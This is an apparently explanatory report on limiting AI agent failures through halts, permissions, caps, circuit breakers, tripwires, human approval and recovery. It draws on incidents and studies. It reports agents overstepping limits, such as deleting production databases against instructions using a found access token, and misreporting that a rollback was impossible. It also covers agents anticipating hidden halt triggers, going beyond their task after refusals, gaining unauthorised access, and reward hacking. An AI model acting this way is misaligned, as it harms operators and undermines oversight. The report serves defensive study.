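The obvious remedy is to give the agents different models. Nagaraj and Lee show that they may still fail together if they respond to one another. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm of the others, because it follows their lead. With only the unrelated faults left, the average harm becomes

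0.15/(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.1 in normal conditions, the harm is 0.17. If λ rises to 0.6 under stress, which again occurs 3% of the time, the harm rises to 0.375. The average over the worst 5% of cases is then 0.29, about 0.12 above the overall average, even though the agents share no model.

Splitting the fleet into separate groups helps if each group has its moments of stress at different times, because calm groups offset the stressed one. But the variation in an average of m independent groups shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Once there are many groups, halving the excess takes about four times as many. Contagion from a single starting point falls much faster, in proportion to 1/m:

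| Separate groups | Largest outbreak from one failure (β = 2) | Excess harm if agents follow one another under stress | Excess harm from a flaw in a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the fleet | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 5% | 0.023 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 1.2% | 0.011 | 0.57 |

Splitting the fleet into groups doesn't limit outbreaks if an attacker starts one in every group, or if agents in different groups can still message one another freely. The third column also overstates the benefit of splitting, because splitting doesn't help when a market panic puts every group under stress at once.

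Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters to illustrate how the risks behave, and didn't estimate them from real agents. Nobody has tested their assumption that agents follow one another more under stress. In an experiment they cite, language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals, so agents may be less prone to herding than people. But the models copied one another more when they were told to maximise profit, which suggests that λ depends partly on how a company sets up its agents.

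### Halting a population of agents

When prevention fails, a halt could stop the harm from spreading. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with automatic halts. The triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. The market's responses would range from higher fees or rate limits for particular agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

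Starting with a local response avoids some of the disruption that fleet-wide stops caused for robotaxis. But a rate limit lowers the branching ratio only if something corrects the failed agents in the meantime. Otherwise each failed agent still misleads just as many others, only more slowly.

Agents might also anticipate the halt. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, and recommend hidden triggers that change over time. Trading halts suggest the opposite danger too. An agent with a deadline has a reason to rush its transactions before a pause, which is known as the magnet effect. Hidden triggers might weaken both responses, but agents that go through several halts could work out roughly where the triggers are. Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to prepare their agents to stop safely. If the triggers are public, they should be set far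 apart, unlike China's two triggers in 2016.

A halt also has to reach every participant. American exchanges had agreed rules and still failed to stop together in March 2020, and agents that belong to different companies may have no shared rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The open internet has no central authority to order a halt, and agents blocked in one market could carry on in another. A central operator would solve that problem, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. The operator would also need to track the work agents delegated, so that shutting down one agent didn't leave its sub-agents running.

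Restarting may be harder for agents than for investors. A trading halt gives investors time to reconsider, but a paused agent resumes with the same model and records. If the shared record still contains an accepted cheat, Vaid's results suggest that agents will start copying it again. If the fault is in the model, every copy of the model still has it. The operator therefore has to remove the cause before restarting the agents a few at a time.

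Tomašev and colleagues present no test of their halts, and say that many of their proposed measures still need development. Researchers could run the same network of agents many times with and without a halt, which they can't do with a stock market. They could measure whether agents rush or hold back near the trigger, how much harm the halt prevents, and how often the failure returns after the restart.

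## What limits can be put on an AI agent, and what do they guarantee?

Nobody has yet tested a halt for a whole population of agents, but a company can already limit each agent it runs. The harness should enforce these limits, because a limit that relies on the model's judgement fails when that judgement is wrong. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) presents a design for agents that manage a company's servers and argues that every limit should hold even if an attacker has taken full control of the model.

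### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can access, and so how much harm one action can do. Choosing which tools the agent gets isn't enough, because the same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on how the agent uses it. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent may change how many copies of a program are running but may not reduce it to zero. It can't delete a program, only propose the deletion for a person to review. Software between the agent and its tools checks the details of each call. The servers also check some of the same rules, in case the agent gets hold of a password and bypasses that software.

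The design comes without measurements, but Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested similar limits. RATION, built by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules that ordinary software then enforces. If the user asks for an email to one person, the software blocks emails to anyone else. In the tests, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read, such as web pages and files. The researchers switched on one kind of limit at a time and measured how often the agent did what the attacker wanted:

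| Limits in force | DTap (telecom tasks) | AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Rules for single actions, from the user's request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also limits on totals, from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also thresholds for unusually high activity | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Rules for single actions made the biggest difference, but on AgentDyn the limits on totals more than halved what was left. These limits matter because actions that are each permitted can add up to harm. For example, an agent that is allowed to restart a service can make it unusable by restarting it repeatedly.

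Permissions can also be too narrow. Across all DTap tasks, a defence that only gave the agent fewer tools cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 11.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 65.7% to 27.3%. With RATION, more attacks succeeded (16.5%), but the agent completed 69.1% of the tasks.

Permission rules cannot stop an action that is allowed but wrong. For example, the agent in the first section that kept paying an old account was using the right tool to pay a real invoice.

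### Hard caps on steps, time and money

A hard cap on attempts is easy to apply to a single task. In a longer job, a late failure may show that an earlier step went wrong, so the harness has to send the work back and give that step more attempts. If every repair resets the attempt count, the job may never end.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove a limit for this case. In their system, each step has an agent that does the work, a separate check that the agent can't alter, and a maximum number of attempts. The step is finished only when the check passes, whatever the agent reports. If the whole job may send work back at most R times, then

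total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the steps' maximums)

A job with five steps, four attempts at each and R = 2 therefore makes at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts, a limit anyone can work out before the job starts.

The proof holds only if all the steps share one repair allowance that nothing refills. If each step had its own allowance and repairs restored it, two steps could send work back to each other forever. The repair count also has to survive a restart. When the researchers kept it in memory instead of the permanent record, restarting the program reset the count and the run never ended.

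Their time limit works differently. Suppose a job has an hour, with five minutes reserved for a handover note. The harness stops the agent's work after 55 minutes so that the agent can write down what it has done. But the harness never interrupts a check, because an unfinished check gives no result, so the job can overrun by the length of one check. In the released software, a check may take as long as the whole time limit, so a one-hour job can last two hours.

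These proofs guarantee that a run stops, but not that it achieves anything. One of the researchers' own runs used up all its attempts because the agent program was returning empty output.

A cap on attempts also limits the computing bill, if the operator knows the most that one attempt can cost. If each attempt costs at most $2, 60 attempts cost at most $120. But an agent can do a lot of harm with little computing. The agent that lost $38,400 in one night might have used only a few dollars' worth, so it needed a cap on the money it paid out.

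### A limit that nothing enforced

After finishing their proofs, Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered that one of their limits didn't work. All 69 of the ready-made jobs released with their software had a time limit. The software displayed the limit before each run and recorded it afterwards, but checked whether time had run out only between attempts. One job with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, and stopped only because another part of the software happened to have its own limit.

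Fixing this exposed a second problem, which was that most of the time limits were too short. In 65 of the 69 jobs, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or 6 seconds each. When the researchers timed real agents, a typical attempt took 48 seconds and the longest took 271. With the limit enforced, a typical agent would have run out of time during its second attempt, so the researchers had to set new limits based on the measured times. The tests had missed both problems because they used a simple stand-in for the agent that finished in under half a second.

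They recommend testing any limit by deleting the code that enforces it and seeing whether any check fails. If none does, the limit is only a label, like the $2 million limit on Knight Capital's account. When they removed the repaired enforcement code, a run with a 2-second limit lasted 60 seconds, and a check now detects this failure.

Passing the test shows that something enforces the limit, but the limit's value may still be wrong. One of the researchers' checks confirmed an incorrect value because they had written the check by copying what the program did instead of working from the rule.

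### Rate limits

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens, and the harness adds r tokens a minute until it is full. (These tokens are permits, unrelated to the pieces of text that a language model writes.) Each action uses up one token. If the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or the harness refuses it. In any period of t minutes, the number of actions is therefore at most

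b + r·t

With b = 10 and r = 2, an agent can take 10 actions at once after a quiet spell, but no more than 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 in half an hour. A larger b allows bigger bursts, and r limits the long-run rate.

This bucket wouldn't have stopped the repeated payments. The agent paid once every five minutes, far below two a minute, so the bucket would never have been empty. With b = 3 and one new token an hour, the agent could have made at most 3 + 8 = 11 payments in the eight-hour night, for a maximum loss of $4,400. But a company with 40 real invoices to pay that night couldn't pay them all under this limit. A separate bucket for each supplier would solve this, since few suppliers need several payments in one night.

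### Software circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker, which blocks calls to a failing service, has three states:

- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. After a set number in a row, say five, it opens.
- **Open.** The breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the service. After a set time, say a minute, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open.** The breaker lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal use resumes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another minute.

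Suppose a bank's payment service is down for half an hour and an agent calls it once a second. A circuit breaker would cut the number of calls reaching the service from 1,800 to about 35, making it easier for the service to recover.

But an ordinary breaker only reacts to calls that fail. A payment to the wrong account still goes through, so the breaker stays closed. Breakers for agents also need to check results. Podala Narasimha's breaker also opens when an agent has repeatedly failed to fix the same thing, when the harness has repeatedly refused its requests, or when a change hasn't improved the problem that prompted it. It then hands the problem to a person. In the paper's example, an agent keeps restarting a program when the actual fault is in a database, and each restart makes things worse. The breaker stops the restarts after a few attempts.

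The half-open state is risky for agents because a test call can do harm. Suppose a breaker opens after two $400 payments that leave the invoice unpaid, then allows one test payment an hour. By morning the agent has made nine payments and lost $3,600. If a person has to reset the breaker, the loss stays at $800. The breaker could also test with a harmless call, such as checking whether the invoice still shows as unpaid.

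### What agents do when something refuses them

Rate limits and circuit breakers work by refusing calls. Ordinary software responds to a refusal by stopping or retrying, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that behaved unsafely after everyday errors, with no attacker involved.

Du and colleagues repeated two of these scenarios with an agent running GPT-5.4. In 12 tasks, the web page the user asked for was missing, and in 18 others, the website refused the agent's requests because of a rate limit. A second model judged whether the agent had done anything seriously out of bounds, such as searching beyond its task or getting around a security control. Without any defence, this happened in 83.3% of the runs with a missing page and 11.1% of those with a rate limit. Usually the agent kept looking for the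 information and tried web addresses that nobody had asked it to visit.

The second figure is based on only two runs, and the refusals came from websites, not from a harness. The results still show why refusing a call may not be enough, because the agent can still try something else. A limit that has to guarantee a maximum loss should end the attempt. The harness stops the run, withdraws the agent's access and leaves a note for a person.

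RATION had no unsafe runs in either scenario. When an agent was much more active than usual for that kind of task, RATION held back the next call and prompted the agent to reconsider instead of ending the run. The agent could then still finish its work, but this safeguard depends on the model responding sensibly. With no failures in 30 runs, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be almost 10%. RATION also sets no firm ceiling on activity, because it raises its warning threshold by half after each warning. A threshold that starts at 20 calls passes 1,000 after ten warnings.

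### Tripwires and false alarms

A tripwire has to tell harmful runs from normal ones, and harmful runs are usually rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month, of which 10 are harmful. The harness gives each run a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Normal runs score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. These invented numbers describe a fairly good detector:

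| Threshold | Harmful runs caught, out of 10 | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1,585 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 227 | 4% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 13 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 83% |

A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but produces far more false alarms. At a threshold of 2, 96% of alarms are false. People who deal with such alarms every day learn that checking them is rarely worth the effort and start to ignore them.

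The best threshold therefore depends on how many alarms the staff can check. If they have time for 18 a month, a threshold of 3 lets them check nearly all the alarms and find about five harmful runs. At a threshold of 2 they could check only one alarm in 13 and would find fewer than one harmful run a month.

It helps to watch only the runs where harm is most likely. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 runs involve payments, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the staff monitor only these runs, with a threshold of 2, they get about 18 alarms a month, and nearly 7 of them are real.

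If the tripwire stops runs automatically, a threshold of 2 would interrupt 227 normal runs a month, or about 2%. That may be acceptable if the agent can stop safely and start again later. But the tripwire would still miss between one and two harmful runs a month, and only a hard cap limits what those runs can do.

### Human approval

The harness can also hold a risky action until a person approves it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the reviewer sees who asked for the action, why, its exact details and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that action and expires after a while. Without these two rules, an agent could get approval to pay one account and then pay another, or act on a week-old approval after circumstances have changed.

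If the harness requires approval for every action, people start approving without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest sorting actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The harness always blocks the most dangerous actions, always allows those with little risk, and sends only the rest to a person. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, similarly reserve their highest risk level for irreversible harm and their lowest for work that people can easily check.

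If an agent makes 300 payments a night and each takes two minutes to review, checking them all takes ten hours. If approval is required only for large payments and payments to new accounts, and there are 15 of these, checking them takes half an hour. But this rule would have let the repeated $400 payments through, because each was small and went to an account already on file, so the payments that need no approval still need a cap on their total.

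Reviewers can fail without anybody noticing. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing the less important agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 6 of 20 planted errors, they are probably approving a similar share of the real ones, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot.

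### Expiry times and sub-agents

An agent can often start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them part of its work. If someone then stops the first agent, its sub-agents may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should automatically stop all its sub-agents. In case the stop signal fails, each sub-agent should also have a time limit, and the system should cap how many can run at once and how many resources they can use.

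Sub-agents have to share their parent's limits. If every agent can run for an hour and each new sub-agent gets a fresh hour, an agent could start a replacement in its 59th minute, the replacement could do the same, and the chain would never end. If the first agent has to stop at 3 a.m., everything it starts should have to stop by 3 a.m. too.

Sub-agents also have to share the caps of the agent that started them, because they can multiply quickly. If an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and this continues for four generations, there are 121 agents, including the first. If each has its own cap of 25 payments, together they can make 3,025.

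When an agent delegates a task, it should pass on only the permissions that task needs. A sub-agent that only looks up account numbers doesn't need permission to make payments. Reid and colleagues also warn that an agent without permission for an action may ask another agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as an order from its own user. The harness should therefore check who originally authorised each sensitive action when an agent tries to take it.

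If a sub-agent ignores every signal to stop, the company can still cut off its access. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents have no passwords of their own and can act only through software that checks their identity. Once the company revokes that identity, the agent's program may keep running but can't change anything.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires the system to cope as well as possible with errors and faults, which developers can achieve through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

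Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither article requires a hard limit on what a system can do before someone stops it. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would have to set the agent's limits itself.

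## Did the limits hold when agents failed, and could the damage be undone?

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, AI agents did serious damage with no attacker involved. In two, an agent deleted a production database, which a company's live service depends on. In the third, an agent ran up a large bill.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his production database even though he had told it to observe a code freeze, a period when nobody changes anything. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a developer's blog post on danilchenko.dev, counts this among four such deletions in ten months.

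The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had permission to change the production database, and withdrawing that permission during the freeze would have prevented such changes. Nearly all the harm came from m, the most harm that one action can do in the first section's formula, so a limit on the number of actions would have made little difference.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. After an incident like this, it is safer to check with the platform what can be recovered than to rely on the agent. Replit later said it would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones, which lowers m for every customer.

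### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production database. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a kind of password for software, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, but it held the production data,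 and a single call deleted it in nine seconds.

The project's rules prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. The rule the agent later quoted was about commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it didn't clearly cover databases. Cursor also advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but they didn't stop the call. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

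A single action can do at most m harm, and here m was the loss of the whole database. A hard cap on the number of actions wouldn't have prevented this, because it has to allow at least one. A spending cap wouldn't have stopped a call that cost almost nothing, and even an instant alarm would have sounded after the data was gone. The harm could have been reduced only by limiting how much a single action could destroy.

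Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says a token could have been restricted to one project and one environment, but admits the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Restricting the token to staging would have protected the production data. However, none of the token types Abdelwahab lists restricts which operations the holder can perform, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete the production database.

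To guard against accidental deletion, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer had deleted through the website. But it erased volumes immediately if the request came through the API, the interface that other programs use. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told them that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway closed this gap by extending the delay to the API. Knight Capital's price limit had a similar gap.

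### The $50,000 hour

The third case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. An unnamed financial firm was using an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. The fullest retelling is Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). The agent reached a record with a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour. The cloud bill came to about $50,000, a figure also given in Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

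As Churchill tells it, nobody had set a limit on the agent's spending, even as an instruction. Taking the round figures, the agent made about 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each:

250 × $3.33 × 60 minutes ≈ $50,000

That is about $830 a minute. A cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or 36 seconds. Here is how some invented limits would have changed the outcome in this case and at PocketOS:

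| Safeguard | Accounting agent's bill | PocketOS's database |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | Deleted |
| Alert at $5,000, after which staff take 15 minutes to stop the agent | $17,500 | Deleted |
| Limit of 10 calls a minute, for an hour | $2,000 | Deleted |
| Spending cap of $500 | $500 | Deleted |
| Access only to what the task needs | $50,000 | Safe |

The rate limit appears effective here only because somebody stopped the agent within the hour. If the agent had kept making 10 calls a minute over a 60-hour weekend, the calls would have cost $120,000.

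The accounting agent could also write directly to the firm's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. A spending cap limits that kind of damage only by ending the run sooner. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, with a person or a second check applying them.

The harness also has to count money as the agent spends it, because cloud providers' billing figures can lag by hours. It has to check that count against the cap during an attempt as well as between attempts, as the harness built by Bhardwaj and colleagues does.

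### Noticing, stopping and repairing

In the accounting case, noticing the failure and stopping it took less than an hour in total, but this can take much longer. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one of them had gone undetected for months. If harm continues at a steady rate, a three-month failure does about 2,000 times as much harm as a one-hour failure.

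An automatic check for faulty records can miss a deletion, because an empty database has no faulty records to find. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of flaw in their own released jobs. An agent could pass such a check by deleting what it was meant to produce.

At PocketOS, Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The harm formula leaves out the time needed for repairs because it covers only the period until the agent stops.

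Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that Railway took two days to recover the database. Railway could do this because it keeps emergency copies at a separate site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The backups that customers could see had seemed to vanish with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, but according to the Railway documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

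### Four ways to undo damage

Engineers have several ways to reverse an action, and each leaves something behind.

| Method | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The system's own records, as they were at an earlier time | Payments, emails and orders already sent |
| Compensating action | The intended result, through a new action such as a refund | Fees, delays and whatever the recipient did in the meantime |
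| Delayed deletion | Deleted data, until the waiting period ends | Other kinds of damage, and deletions that nobody notices in time |
| Separate backup | The data as of the last copy | Everything that changed since |

Compensating actions, each of which reverses one step of a job, suit long jobs that involve several companies' systems. If a step fails, the software reverses the completed steps, starting with the most recent. Database researchers call this arrangement a saga. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The designer has to write the compensating actions in advance, and some steps, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, can't be reversed.

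Delayed deletion works only if the delay is longer than the time it takes somebody to notice the deletion. Railway's delay is 48 hours, so a volume deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday is permanently gone at 6 p.m. on Sunday, too early for a company whose staff return on Monday morning. A 72-hour delay would cover an ordinary weekend but not a long one. The agent must also lack permission to shorten the delay or empty the bin.

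The delay also covers only the operations it was built for. It could not help a Railway customer who had deleted data inside a running database, because the volume was still there and there was no volume deletion to cancel. The customer asked the company to look for an emergency copy (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

How well a backup protects data depends on its age and where it is stored. Before Railway recovered the data, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup that lacked every booking made since. With a daily backup, it would have lost at most a day's bookings. Whoever can delete the data should not also be able to delete the backup, because if one token can delete both, the backup is no protection against an agent that holds that token.

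After PocketOS's temporary restoration, customers who had signed up during those three months were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still charging them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

The same mismatch can make an agent repeat a payment. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 2:00 a.m., the agent pays a $400 invoice at 2:01, and the computer crashes at 2:02. The harness correctly restores the state from 2:00, in which the invoice is unpaid, but the bank's records still include the first payment. The agent then pays the invoice again.

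Wang and colleagues thought restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, largely because doing so also brings back any bad plan the agent had already made.

A supplier can be paid twice even if nothing crashes. The bank may make the payment and send a confirmation that never arrives. From the agent's side, this looks the same as a failed payment, so a harness that automatically retries after an error will pay again.

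*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a change succeeds but the confirmation is lost. The researchers built 36 office tasks in eight areas, including payments, cloud services and customer records, and used 12 of them for the main study. Each agent did each task twice under the same settings, once with everything working and once with the software dropping the confirmation after one successful change. The researchers checked what had happened in the outside systems as well as whether the agent finished, because an agent that charges a customer twice can still report success.

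The main study ran two small Llama models on 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one ordinary run and one with a fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the ordinary runs. When an agent completed the ordinary run, it also got the faulty one right 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3% of the faulty runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With simple retries, they recovered in about 21% and 22% of the runs they could otherwise complete, and duplicates appeared in 66% and 51% of all faulty runs. The retries followed a fixed rule, so these figures reflect the rule more than the models' judgement.

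They also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In five of the 12, nothing prevented a duplicate, and simple retries in the main study produced one every time. In three others, the outside system blocked a duplicate or a repeat overwrote the first change. How often agents pay twice in real use depends on which services they call and how often confirmations get lost, which the study didn't measure, so the 53.3% isn't an estimate of that rate. If one confirmation in 1,000 goes missing and an agent makes 300 payments a night through an unprotected service, retries will cause a double payment about every three nights.

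### Let the receiving system catch the repeat

The usual defence is a unique key on each request, which lets the receiving system discard repeats. When Sah and colleagues added keys in the main study, the recovery rate rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and with 12 tasks this difference could be due to chance. The rise was small because only three of the services recognised the keys. In those three, every capable run recovered and there were no duplicates.

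The researchers then made all 12 services recognise keys and repeated the test with the two newer models. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. The remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses. If a company's bank ignores keys, the keys its harness generates don't provide this protection.

The key also has to identify the intended action. In UndoBench, the software calculated the key from the task and the exact details of the call. If a model writes "Invoice 1042" the first time and "invoice no. 1042" the second, the keys differ and both payments go through. Two genuine payments with identical details would get the same key, and the second would never happen. A harness can avoid both problems by assigning one key to each invoice before the model writes anything.

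A private log on the agent's side helped very little. Sah and colleagues tested a restricted version of a method they had developed themselves, which recorded every attempted change. It recovered in 43.9% of capable runs, about the same as simple retries. The log showed that the agent had sent a request but not whether the other system had acted on it. Asking that system before retrying worked much better, although the researchers added this method after the main study. They compared the methods on four tasks, with the fault at different moments:

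| Response to an error | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before anything has changed, a retry is safe and the more elaborate methods add nothing. Faults halfway through a job are the hardest to recover from, as with the half-moved customer records. Checking the current state first allowed recovery only in the cloud task, where the agent could see that the new version of a service already existed and could finish switching to it. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked further changes, and the agent could not repair that. Designing the job so that it never leaves a half-finished state is a better defence than any of these recovery methods.

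The tests used simulated services and one fault per run. They did not cover a fault during a compensating action, such as a refund. If the refund's confirmation went missing, a retry might refund the customer twice.

### What collections of incidents can show

Incidents such as PocketOS are useful because they show how a failure happens. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a token for managing web addresses could delete a database, and Railway changed its API within days. Several cases together can show that the same gap recurs. At both Replit and PocketOS, the agent was instructed not to make destructive changes but had the access to make them.

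Collections of published incidents can't show how often limits fail. A company whose hard cap stops an agent after it spends $500 has little to report, while a founder who loses a database has good reason to write about it. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times and limits contain the damage in 950 cases. If companies publish 1% of the contained failures and half of the others, the public sees about 10 contained failures and 25 uncontained ones. Limits would appear to have failed in more than 70% of cases, when they actually failed in 5%. Collections also leave out runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't give a failure rate for agents either.

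Many entries rest on the same few accounts. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes the case from press reports. Mallett's article wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, which was a separate company. These three sources repeat Crane's post, with some errors added, so they are not independent confirmations.

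*Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Its publisher, Cyera, sells a product for controlling agents. The individual cases may still be real and worth reading, but the total is a poor guide to how common such damage is, because it depends on which failures became public and which ones Cyera chose to include.

A company can get better figures by using its own harness to record every run and every time a limit stopped one. It can also plant faults, as Sah and colleagues did, and count how many get past each limit. Regulators already require something similar of American exchanges, which must report on every market-wide trading halt, whether or not it worked.

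## Can an AI system be built to limit itself?

Permissions and caps work only where somebody thought to put them. Railway, for instance, delayed deletions that came through its website but not those that came through its API. An AI system that limited itself might also avoid harm in cases nobody listed, much as a TRIGA reactor ends a surge in power no matter what caused it.

### Why searching harder can do more harm

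Designers usually give a learning system a score to raise, but the score leaves out something they want. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It travelled in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

A weak system may never find a very harmful plan that scores higher than every plan that does what its designers meant. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is like this. A system that compares 10 random plans and picks the best has a 0.1% chance of picking a harmful one. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. The score also doesn't limit how bad the chosen plan can be, because it doesn't measure the harm. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues,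 2016) therefore warns that a more capable system can be less likely to do what its designers meant.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a broad class of methods that use an imperfect score to select a model's answers. It shows that as the selection gets stricter, the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues looked for this in a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). A neural network proposed several actions, and a checker predicted the result of each and picked the best. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker. With errors in its estimates of where objects were, the checker chose 95 unsafe actions that it had predicted were safe when there were 5 candidates, and 161 when there were 75. On one task, handing over a soda, the robot's success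 rate fell from 50% to 10%. But across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of runs that finished safely rose slightly, from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0% with 75 candidates.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that searches less hard for the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work, which she presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what careful people do in the same job. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often it occurs in the source. The quantilizer imitates the source when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action the source could produce.

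Let D(a) be the chance that the source takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm that action does, which is never negative. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides by q to make their chances add up to 1:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for the actions it keeps, and 0 for the rest

No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source, and the expected harm is

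Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

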